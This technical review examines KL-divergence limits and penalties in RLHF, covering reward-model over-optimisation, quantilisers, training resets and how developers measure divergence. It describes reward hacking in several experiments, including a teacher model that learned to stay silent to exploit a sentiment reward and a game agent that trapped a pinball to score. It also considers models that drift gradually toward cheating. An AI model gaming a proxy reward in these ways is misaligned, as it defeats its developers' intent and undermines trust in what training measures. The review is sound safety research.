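Stopping at 2 nats instead of 8 would keep at least three quarters of the gain and lower the ceiling on the probability of the one-in-a-million outcome from 63% to 18%. This supports the case for small KL budgets in *To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence*. Best-of-n has a much lower ceiling because it also caps the likelihood ratio. Best-of-19 has a divergence of 2 nats and can raise the outcome's probability to at most 19 in a million.

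Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods of optimisation. Best-of-n stays close to the base policy. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the last one, and without a KL penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of updates. Some of that divergence may come from changes unrelated to the reward, while a well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little divergence. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

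### Whether a KL penalty improves the trade-off

Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in most of these experiments because their tests had found no benefit from it. At a given divergence, policies trained with a penalty earned a higher proxy score but no higher gold score. The penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping training early would have. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

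Gao and colleagues trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which also discourages each update from moving the policy far from a recent version of itself. This slows the policy's divergence from the base policy, and it seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, though they did not know why.

On this evidence, a KL limit determines how far along the curve a policy goes but doesn't improve the curve. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that this is to be expected, because a policy with a smaller KL limit still maximises an imperfect proxy. It therefore recommends correcting the reward itself.

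*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compares the usual KL penalty with an objective that encourages varied output and makes no reference to a base policy. When researchers trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on the second objective, it over-optimised rapidly unless the learning rate was at most a tenth of the one that worked with a KL penalty. The penalty kept training stable at the higher rate, provided the researchers tuned its strength. A Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters stayed stable with only a small divergence, so a KL budget that suits one model may not suit another. These results are compatible with those of Gao and colleagues, because a penalty can stabilise training without raising the gold score at a given divergence.

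The second experiment, in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), changes the penalty during training. One version keeps the original base policy and weakens the penalty in stages, to half its initial strength, then a third, and so on, which did notably better than a fixed penalty. Another version keeps the strength constant but resets the base policy at each stage to the policy just trained, and did better still. In theory both versions have the same best policy at every stage, because reweighting by exp(r/β) twice is the same as reweighting once with half the penalty. The difference must therefore come from the path training takes. The researchers think resets help by keeping the policy near a region where the reward model has already proved reliable.

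Resets weaken the KL ceiling, however, because each one replaces the base policy and so changes q. Suppose each stage has a hard limit of 1 nat. The first stage can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million outcome to 9.5%. After a reset, the second can raise it from 9.5% to 68%. A single stage with a limit of 2 nats could have raised it to only 18%. The final policy would be about 8.7 nats from the original base policy, although the developers never measured more than 1 nat in either stage.

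### How much data the proxy needs

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. With fewer than about 2,000, the proxies predicted the gold labels hardly better than chance. Beyond that, more data improved the results, but not according to any clear formula. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once didn't change the gold score, while using four times as many comparisons raised it a lot.

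Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) returned to this question with newer models in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers to each. They optimised by best-of-n, with n up to 8,192, and by exponentially reweighting the same answers, which approximates the best policy under a KL penalty.

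For each amount of data, they recorded the highest gold score that any amount of optimisation achieved. This peak grew very slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 80.3% for a square root and 57.1% for a straight line. A plain logarithm did almost as well, at 99.0%, and did slightly better than the formula when noise changed about a third of the training labels. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula.

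Aouad and colleagues derive the formula from a model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If m comparisons are relevant to the prompt at hand, any policy satisfies

gain in true reward ≤ σ√( 2 · min{ D, ln(1 + 2m) } ).

The first term in the minimum gives the square-root bound, and the second comes from the data. Once the KL divergence D is well above ln m, where m is the number of comparisons, further divergence cannot increase true reward and may only exploit errors, so the developers should limit D to roughly ln m. The experiment's largest dataset had 500 times as many comparisons as its smallest, so this rule would allow only 6.2 more nats for the largest.

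The rule gives the KL budget that is best for reward, which can be far too large for safety. With 3,000 relevant comparisons, the budget is about 8 nats, which allows an outcome with a one-in-a-million chance under the base policy to reach a probability of up to 63%. Aouad and colleagues did not train any policy by reinforcement learning or collect human preferences, and they name both as next steps.

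The original formula for reinforcement learning also applies to methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, such as DPO. Rafailov, Chittepu, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, had no proxy score to plot, so they used GPT-4 to judge how often the trained model's answers beat human ones. The formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. They also found that smaller models and models with smaller KL budgets relied more on simple features such as answer length, so a small budget can limit how far a policy moves without preventing it from relying on such features. Correcting the objective for length changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate, but it did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

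All these studies use a model to measure true reward. Gao and colleagues note that real labellers can prefer an answer that only appears to do what they want, and a gold model cannot reveal this error. The proxies may also resemble the gold model more than they resemble people. Finally, Gao and colleagues' policies were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and the team expects that the curves may not hold for policies that can.

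### A teacher with 10 or 20 nats to spend

Cohen and colleagues studied how a language model behaves under a fixed KL budget. The model plays a teacher in a written conversation, and the open language model Mixtral plays the student. The teacher's base policy is also Mixtral, without further training. After each student reply, the teacher earns a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a small sentiment classifier rates the reply. Positive replies are a plausible sign of good teaching in ordinary conversations, but nobody would want a teacher to maximise this reward.

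The researchers first tried the usual method, which subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward for the divergence at each token. Once the teacher found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, and any penalty strong enough to prevent this also kept the teacher from learning. They then built the limit into the network as a total divergence budget of either 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens. At each token, the network outputs how much of the remaining budget to use, and the program mixes the network's probabilities with the base policy's in the proportion that gives this divergence.

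With a KL limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student also replied with silence, which the classifier scored as neutral, or 0.5. Silent exchanges use few tokens, so the teacher could collect many of these rewards before the conversation ended. It also learned to leave out the blank lines between turns, which made room for more exchanges. A limit of 10 nats was too low for the teacher to remove the blank lines or guarantee silence, but it still used nearly all 10 nats to steer the conversation towards silence.

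Much of the divergence came in the first few replies. After several empty turns, the base policy gave a high probability to another, so staying silent added very little divergence, much like the repeated refunds in the kettle example.

Cohen and colleagues then extended the conversations to 512 tokens without increasing the budget, which halved the average divergence per token. The proportion of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and increased with 20, whereas the longer conversations should have looked more normal if divergence per token determined how odd they looked. This result supports measuring D over a whole episode, as the proofs do.

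To assess quality, the researchers showed pairs of transcripts to GPT-3.5 and asked which teacher was better and which was more complex or unpredictable.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against the base policy | Base policy, 84.7% | Base policy, 71.0% |
| 20 nats against the base policy | Base policy, 88.7% | Base policy, 96.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 10 nats, 82.3% | 10 nats, 85.7% |

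The margins of error are between 2 and 5 percentage points, as expected from about 300 pairs of transcripts. They do not cover variation between the few training runs. The researchers ran the 20-nat experiment three times and the 10-nat experiment four times, but discarded one of the four because the teacher had learned to earn much less reward than in the others. The discarded run may be a sign that training does not always find the exploit. The seven runs took about 25 days on two graphics processors.

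### The argument from one conversation in 22,000

Cohen and colleagues use this result to argue that the teacher moved further from real conversations than from its base policy. If a policy makes an outcome certain while diverging from its base policy by 10 nats, the base policy must produce that outcome with a probability of at least e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who keeps saying nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the teacher diverges by more than 10 nats from the process that produced the data, even though it diverges by at most 10 from its base policy.

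The figure of 22,000 applies only if the teacher is always silent, and the 10-nat teacher was not. If it followed the silent pattern in half of its conversations, the pattern would have to occur in fewer than one real conversation in 1.9 billion for the divergence to exceed 10 nats. Rates that low are hard to judge intuitively. The data may also include transcripts with missing text, which would make blank turns more common in the data than silent teachers are in real life.

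The experiment better supports a narrower claim, that optimisation within a modest KL budget can amplify a simple behaviour that the base policy would rarely show. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not test every part of their theorem on imitated base policies. In the theorem, the behaviour is simple because it maximises the reward, whereas silence in the experiment is simple for other reasons. The harm in the experiment was also mild, as the teacher merely seemed rude.

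### Quantilisers in three games

Carey compared quantilisers with pure imitation and with full optimisation on three small control tasks. In each task, he gave the system a proxy reward and used the true reward only for scoring.

| Task | Proxy reward | What the optimiser did | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a car out of a valley | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish | 901 |
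| Make a one-legged robot hop forwards | Forward lean | Leaned forwards and fell over | 3,835 |
| Play video pinball | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it scored indefinitely | 380 |

In the pinball task, the true reward was the game score minus a penalty for time spent with the ball trapped. Carey ranked the human demonstrations by proxy reward and trained networks to imitate the top fraction f. He reports results for f = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs for each value, but his description of the method gives a range from 0.125 to 0.5.

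The quantilisers beat the optimisers on true reward in all three tasks. For the hopping robot, the quantiliser with f = 0.01 also earned substantially more than plain imitation, but larger values of f brought little improvement. In the other two tasks, the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation.

The theory predicted a different pattern, because pinball is the only one of the three tasks in which the hidden reward has an upper limit of zero, as the quantiliser's guarantee requires. However, the networks had few examples to learn from. With f = 0.01, the top fraction contains about 38 demonstrations for hopping, 9 for the car and about 4 for pinball. A poor result with four examples is weak evidence about quantilisation itself. A small f also requires many demonstrations, since a designer who wants a hundred from the top hundredth must collect ten thousand.

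### Measuring the tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues' theorem on catastrophic Goodhart applies only to heavy-tailed rewards, so they checked whether existing reward models produce them. They tested two open models, a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, then used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 2.

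The scores for Llama's text looked roughly normally distributed, as did the smaller model's scores for random strings. For Starling's scores on random strings, one outlier could indicate a heavy tail, but another statistical test was consistent with a light one. Llama's text is the more relevant test because developers start from a working language model rather than random tokens.

Sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for them with a method designed to break language models' safeguards. The best string they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of about −0.33. That string has a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰ under Llama. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of about 13.35 nats and would gain only 0.026 points of reward. Selecting good answers from Llama's ordinary output would gain far more reward for the same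 divergence.

These measurements suggest that the two reward models are not prone to the catastrophic failure in the theorem, but they cannot rule it out. A sample of 16,000 answers will usually miss an error that occurs once in a trillion, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings. The measurements are also of the proxy reward, not its error, though a light-tailed proxy usually has light-tailed errors.

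In the earlier experiments, Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall as optimisation increased, but it should keep rising if errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are not independent, because answers that the proxy overrates may have features that people actively dislike. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models too.

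### χ² and KL penalties on the same tasks

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the χ² penalty from their theorem on benchmark tasks known for reward hacking. They compared it with a KL penalty, applying each penalty to both the policies' choices of action and the share of time the policies spent in each situation. To estimate the penalties on time spent, they trained a separate network to tell the optimised policy's behaviour from the base policy's.

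In every task, penalties based on the share of time led to higher true reward than penalties on action choices. The χ² penalty often did better than the KL penalty, and its results depended less on the penalty's strength. The second advantage may matter more outside the laboratory, where developers cannot tune the penalty against the true reward.

The experiment supports the theorem's practical advice, but it does not show that χ² limits protect against very rare outcomes, because the network estimates the divergence from sampled behaviour. A situation that never appears in the samples does not affect the estimate, however much it contributes to the true χ² divergence.

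### What the results have in common

Across very different tasks, strong optimisation of an imperfect proxy made the true result worse. A KL limit prevented this only if it stopped optimisation early enough, and the right stopping point depended on the method, the model and the data. Milder optimisation, using a smaller divergence, a quantiliser or a χ² penalty, usually did better than full optimisation. Carey's results show that it does not always do better than the unmodified base policy.

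The numbers are much harder to compare. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a divergence of 10 nats corresponded to best-of-60,000 sampling, which caps every likelihood ratio at 60,000. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, the same divergence was spread over a conversation, with no such cap. Carey did not measure divergence, and his networks may have been closer to or further from the base policy than a perfect quantiliser would be. The measures of success also differ, from a gold model's scores to GPT-3.5's assessments of a conversation. Only Laidlaw and colleagues compared KL with a stricter measure on the same tasks, and none of these studies compared a KL budget with a quantiliser on a language model.

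None of them tested the ceiling on p directly, either. Researchers could do so safely by choosing a harmless behaviour that the base policy shows once in 10,000 answers, such as ending with a particular phrase, and training a policy to produce it as often as possible with a divergence of 0.1 nats. Under the theorem, the trained policy could show the behaviour in at most 2.3% of answers, while a quantiliser with the same divergence could reach only 0.011%.

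## What current training practice shows about using the bound

To calculate the ceiling on p for a real model, a developer needs an upper limit on q, the base policy's probability of the outcome. The developer also needs D, the divergence over everything the optimised policy does in one use. Developers can estimate q by testing only if the outcome is fairly common or easy to simulate. D is much easier to obtain, but the KL figures developers log during training often measure something else.

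### How many tests it takes to show that an outcome is rare

Suppose testers run the base policy n times and never see the outcome. If the outcome has probability q on each run, the chance of this is (1 − q)ⁿ, or about e^(−nq), which falls to 5% when nq is about 3. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that q is below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing at this confidence level that an outcome is rarer than one in a million takes about three million runs if the outcome never occurs, and about 4.7 million if it occurs once.

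A developer can afford to sample three million short answers, but three million hour-long agent tasks would take 342 years of running time. If the tasks ran in a simulator, the developer could spread that time over many machines. Nobody can repeat a real bank run or epidemic three million times, and results from simulated ones are only as reliable as the simulator. The developer also has to recognise the outcome when it occurs, and an automated grader that wrongly flags one transcript in 10,000 would raise about 300 false alarms in three million runs.

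More testing lowers the KL ceiling slowly, because it depends on the logarithm of q. Ten thousand clean runs show that q is below about one in 3,300, which gives a ceiling of 18% at 1 nat. Three hundred times as many runs lower it only to 9.5%. Testing helps far more under a cap on the likelihood ratio. For a quantiliser with f = 0.1, the same increase in runs lowers the limit from 0.3% to 0.001%.

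The rule of three also applies only to the kinds of prompt the testers sampled. *PosteriorBench* (2026) points out that people use a released model far more often than its testers did, and with more varied inputs, so behaviour too rare to show up in testing can still occur after release.

### Estimating smaller probabilities

If an outcome is much rarer than one in n, a sample of n runs will almost always miss it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that such a sample cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. The paper studies how often a random prompt makes a model give a particular token, in the simple case where the model always gives its most likely next token. One approach is importance sampling, which draws prompts from a distribution that makes the token more common, then weights each result to correct for the change.

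Newer methods handle longer outputs. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal activity to judge which partial answers are most likely to end in the rare event, then allocates more of its samples to continuing those answers. In its tests on safety-related tasks, this gave more reliable estimates than plain sampling.

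*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) measures rare, severe behaviour using only a model's outputs. Its method scores each response for severity and raises the threshold in stages. About a tenth of the cases at each stage pass the next threshold, so measuring a one-in-a-million event takes about six stages. In several of the paper's tests, severe behaviour was common enough to measure without the later stages.

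Both methods depend on warning signs. They work well if a harmful answer develops gradually, but there may be no warning before a single token that deletes a database. They can also miss a route to the outcome, which makes the estimate of q, and therefore the ceiling, too low. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adds that finding a failure does not establish how probable it is.

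Developers can calculate the base policy's exact probability of any text. Adding the probabilities of all the harmful texts they know about gives a lower limit on q, but the ceiling requires an upper limit. *PosteriorBench* therefore sets the harder task of sampling the probable transcripts that show a given behaviour, in roughly the proportions in which the model would produce them. It finds that training a sampler can get past the point where other methods level off, but only with a prohibitive amount of compute.

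### Measuring D

A developer can estimate D without observing a rare event. The usual method, described in Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is to sample answers from the optimised policy, add up the log likelihood ratios of all the tokens in each answer, and average over the answers. This requires both models' token probabilities, which outsiders seldom have for commercial systems. The prompts should also resemble those the model will receive in use.

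The KL figure in a training log can differ from D, often because it is an average per token. Reasoning models use many tokens because they write out their working before they answer. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, gives a mean length of 14,628 tokens for answers generated during reinforcement learning. At that length, 0.001 nats per token adds up to a divergence of 14.6 nats, enough to make a one-in-a-million outcome certain.

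The logged KL figure may also come from outdated samples. Many developers train reasoning models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which draws several answers to the same question and makes the better ones more likely. GRPO often uses one batch of answers for several updates, so the policy changes while the samples stay the same. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) shows that GRPO's KL estimate doesn't correct for this change. To do so, it should weight each token by its current probability divided by its probability when sampled.

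In an extreme case, this error can leave almost all of the divergence out of the estimate. Suppose the optimised policy takes an action half the time, the base policy takes it once in a million times, and the estimate uses samples from the base policy. The true divergence is 6.2 nats, but the uncorrected estimate averages 0.31 nats. Samples in real training are usually only a few updates old, so the error is smaller, and using samples from the current policy removes it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) adds the missing correction, mainly because the old estimate made training unstable.

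Researchers who compare trained models with their base models often use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two policies from their midpoint. *Rebellious Student* (2026) and *Sparse but Critical* (2026) both apply it token by token. It never exceeds 0.69 nats per token, so it barely reflects how rare an action was under the base policy. If training raises an action's probability to 50%, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.22 nats whether the base policy took the action once in a million times or once in a trillion. D is more than twice as large for the once-in-a-trillion action. These measurements show where training changes a model, but a developer cannot use them to calculate the ceiling.

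### Penalties, limits and trust regions

A KL limit sets a maximum divergence, whereas a KL penalty subtracts β from the reward for each nat of divergence. According to Lambert, most systems for training language models on human preferences use a penalty. If rewards run from 0 to 1, no policy can gain more than 1 point over the base policy, so any policy that still scores higher than the base policy after the penalty must have a divergence of at most 1/β nats.

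This maximum can be very large. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a KL coefficient of 0.04 in its standard GRPO setup and 0.001 for a language model learning school mathematics. If applied to a whole answer's divergence from the base policy, these coefficients would allow up to 25 and 1,000 nats respectively. GRPO rescales rewards, so these figures show only the order of magnitude. With 25 nats, a policy could make an outcome certain even if its base probability were one in 72 billion.

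Trust-region methods, such as TRPO and PPO, limit how far each update moves the policy from the one that generated the latest data. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou et al., 2026) explains that improvement is guaranteed only within a small region around that policy. PPO enforces the limit roughly, using the likelihood ratio of each sampled token. Once the ratio leaves a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2, moving it further does not increase the training objective.

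These limits aren't relative to the original base policy, so the total divergence from it can keep growing. If each update makes an action 1.2 times as likely, 72 updates can raise its probability from one in a million to one in two. Olmo 3 trained its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model for 750 steps of reinforcement learning, and a later version for 2,300.

Qi and colleagues criticise PPO for limiting the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, instead of the amount of probability that moves. Raising a token's probability from 0.01% to 1% is a hundredfold increase, so PPO discourages it, although less than one percentage point moves. Cutting another token's probability from 99% to 80% moves 19 percentage points, but PPO allows it because the ratio is 0.81. They instead limit a measure of divergence such as total variation, which made training faster and more stable in their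 experiments. But PPO's rule may be safer for rare harmful actions, because it discourages large likelihood ratios within each update, somewhat like a quantiliser's cap.

### What happens when developers reset the reference

Some recipes keep a KL penalty but regularly update the reference policy. In *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* (2025), for example, the reference moves part of the way towards the latest model at fixed intervals. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove that resets can make learning much more efficient.

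They first describe a failure they call coverage collapse. In a problem they construct, the base policy gives the best answer at least one time in six. They train this policy with REINFORCE, the simple method on which PPO and GRPO build. The average reward rises throughout, but the policy moves towards answers that are good rather than best, and the probability of the best answer becomes exponentially small. Raising that probability again takes exponentially many steps, even if every update follows the exact gradient.

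A KL penalty towards the base policy doesn't prevent this collapse. Any penalty weak enough to let the policy approach the best possible reward also allows the collapse. KL(optimised‖base) is a poor test for omissions. A policy can never give an answer that the base policy gives one time in six, and still have a divergence of only 0.18 nats.

With resets, developers can use a strong penalty at every stage, because each stage only has to improve the policy a little. Let C be the number of attempts the base policy needs on average to produce a best answer. Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that if training solves each stage accurately enough, the policy's average reward after T stages is within β ln(2C)/T of the best possible. With C = 6, a penalty of β = 1 point per nat and 100 stages, the shortfall is at most 0.025 points. On most prompts, the policy also continues to give best answers at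 least half as often as the base policy did. They also prove that versions of PPO and GRPO with resets can reach the required accuracy efficiently, but this proof covers only a simplified model in which training adjusts weights on fixed features.

Resets also allow the total divergence to grow, as in the earlier example with a limit of 1 nat per stage. A strong penalty at every stage does not prevent this, because the effects accumulate. Suppose a faulty reward gives 1 point to an outcome with a base probability of one in a million and 0 to all others, and the penalty is 1 point per nat. With a fixed reference, the outcome's probability stays below three in a million. With a reset after each stage, it reaches 55% after 14 stages. No stage moves the policy more than 0.13 nats from where that stage began, and the 14 divergences add up to only 0.29 nats, but the final policy is 6.9 nats from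 the original base policy.

A developer can avoid this mistake by keeping a copy of the original base policy and comparing the final model with it. For example, Olmo 3's reasoning models first imitate worked examples, then learn from comparisons through DPO, and finally go through reinforcement learning. A divergence measured from the start of the last stage leaves out the changes from the first two. The developer must measure q and D from the same base policy.

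### Reasoning models without a KL penalty

Several recent recipes for training reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty. They rely heavily on rewards for results that a program can check, such as a correct mathematical answer or code that passes its tests.

*MiMo* (2025), a report on a Xiaomi model, says that removing the KL penalty "unleashes the full potential of the policy model" without making training unstable. *Olmo 3* describes removing it as common practice, gives a similar reason, and reports that doing so did not lead to over-optimisation. *Magistral* (2025), which covers Mistral's first reasoning models, reports that the policy diverges substantially even with a penalty, so measuring the divergence doesn't justify the compute needed to run a second copy of the model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps a penalty but varies its strength by subject, and finds that a weak penalty or none can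 work better in mathematics.

*Learning When to Think* (2026) trains a model to decide how much reasoning a question needs. It drops the KL penalty because the model must learn behaviour that its base policy rarely shows, such as answering at once. A limit on KL divergence would restrict this useful behaviour for the same reason that it restricts both the rare cure and the rare catastrophe. In Magistral's training, the penalty was too weak to act as a limit, so the results don't show whether an effective limit would have been useful.

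The evidence on removing the KL penalty is mixed. When *APO* (2025) trained models to reason about images, the model without a penalty learned faster and scored higher on a reasoning test at most stages of training, but its score later fell. The model with a penalty kept improving and did better on general tests throughout. *Target Policy Optimization* found that removing the penalty made GRPO's error rise during training when rewards were sparse. However, that penalty measured divergence from the policy that generated the latest data, so the result supports limiting each update rather than staying close to a base policy.

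A program that checks answers is usually harder to exploit than a reward model. But Olmo 3 is also trained without a KL penalty on open-ended conversations, which another language model grades.

### How much the KL term contributes to good behaviour

Game-playing systems in the 2010s often scored well in ways nobody intended, while language models seem to do so less often. One optimistic explanation may be that newer training methods change the probabilities of actions only a little at a time. If training rewards a system for helping people leave a building through the front door, it is unlikely to blow up the building as the Outcome Pump did, unless something similar has worked before.

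In principle, an improbable plan raises D, however natural the prose, provided that the developer measures D over the whole transcript. A sceptic could object that the KL term mainly keeps individual sentences natural, and that a model could write fluent paragraphs that lead step by step to cheating. Once a transcript has begun to move towards cheating, the base policy may well continue in the same direction, as it did with the silence in Cohen and colleagues' experiment, so the rest of the plan adds little to D.

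The optimistic argument doesn't depend on a KL term. Reinforcement learning directly rewards only actions the policy tries, and the policy will seldom try an action with a one-in-a-million probability. This gives some protection against a sudden leap to bizarre behaviour, but much less against a gradual change, in which each successful shortcut makes a slightly worse one more likely.

If training mostly reweights what the base model could already do, the trained model may stay fairly close to it even without a penalty. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compares models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The KL divergence is largest in the first few tokens and then drops sharply. Training makes certain opening words more likely, and these act as a cue for the reasoning that follows. When the base version of Qwen3-14B begins its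 answer with the cue, it is almost as accurate as the version trained with reinforcement learning.

*Rebellious Student* also finds, in a test on 30 hard problems, that models trained with GRPO stay close to the base policy at most tokens. Another method, which encourages more exploration, changes far more tokens, so the pattern depends on the training method. The title of *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning expands or shrinks what a base model can do.

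Training that only selects a better opening can still produce a substantial KL divergence from the base policy. Suppose the base policy begins 1% of its answers with a particular opening, and the trained model always does. The divergence is 4.6 nats, even if the two models continue identically after that opening. Another policy with the same divergence could raise the probability of an outcome from one in a million to 38%.

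There is better evidence that staying close to the starting model preserves its existing skills. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which the KL divergence on a new task predicted how much a model forgot of earlier tasks, with an R² of 0.96. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than imitating examples, apparently because it tends to find solutions close to the starting model. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) also found consistently lower divergence after reinforcement learning than after imitation. Lambert says this is partly because reinforcement learning trains the model on its own outputs. This may explain why Magistral kept most of its original abilities without a KL penalty.

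Low forgetting is only weak evidence that rare outcomes remain rare, because the experiments Lambert describes measured KL(base‖optimised), the opposite direction to D. If training raises an action's probability from one in a trillion to one in a hundred, KL(base‖optimised) can be as low as 0.01 nats, and the model's scores on tests of its old skills would barely change.
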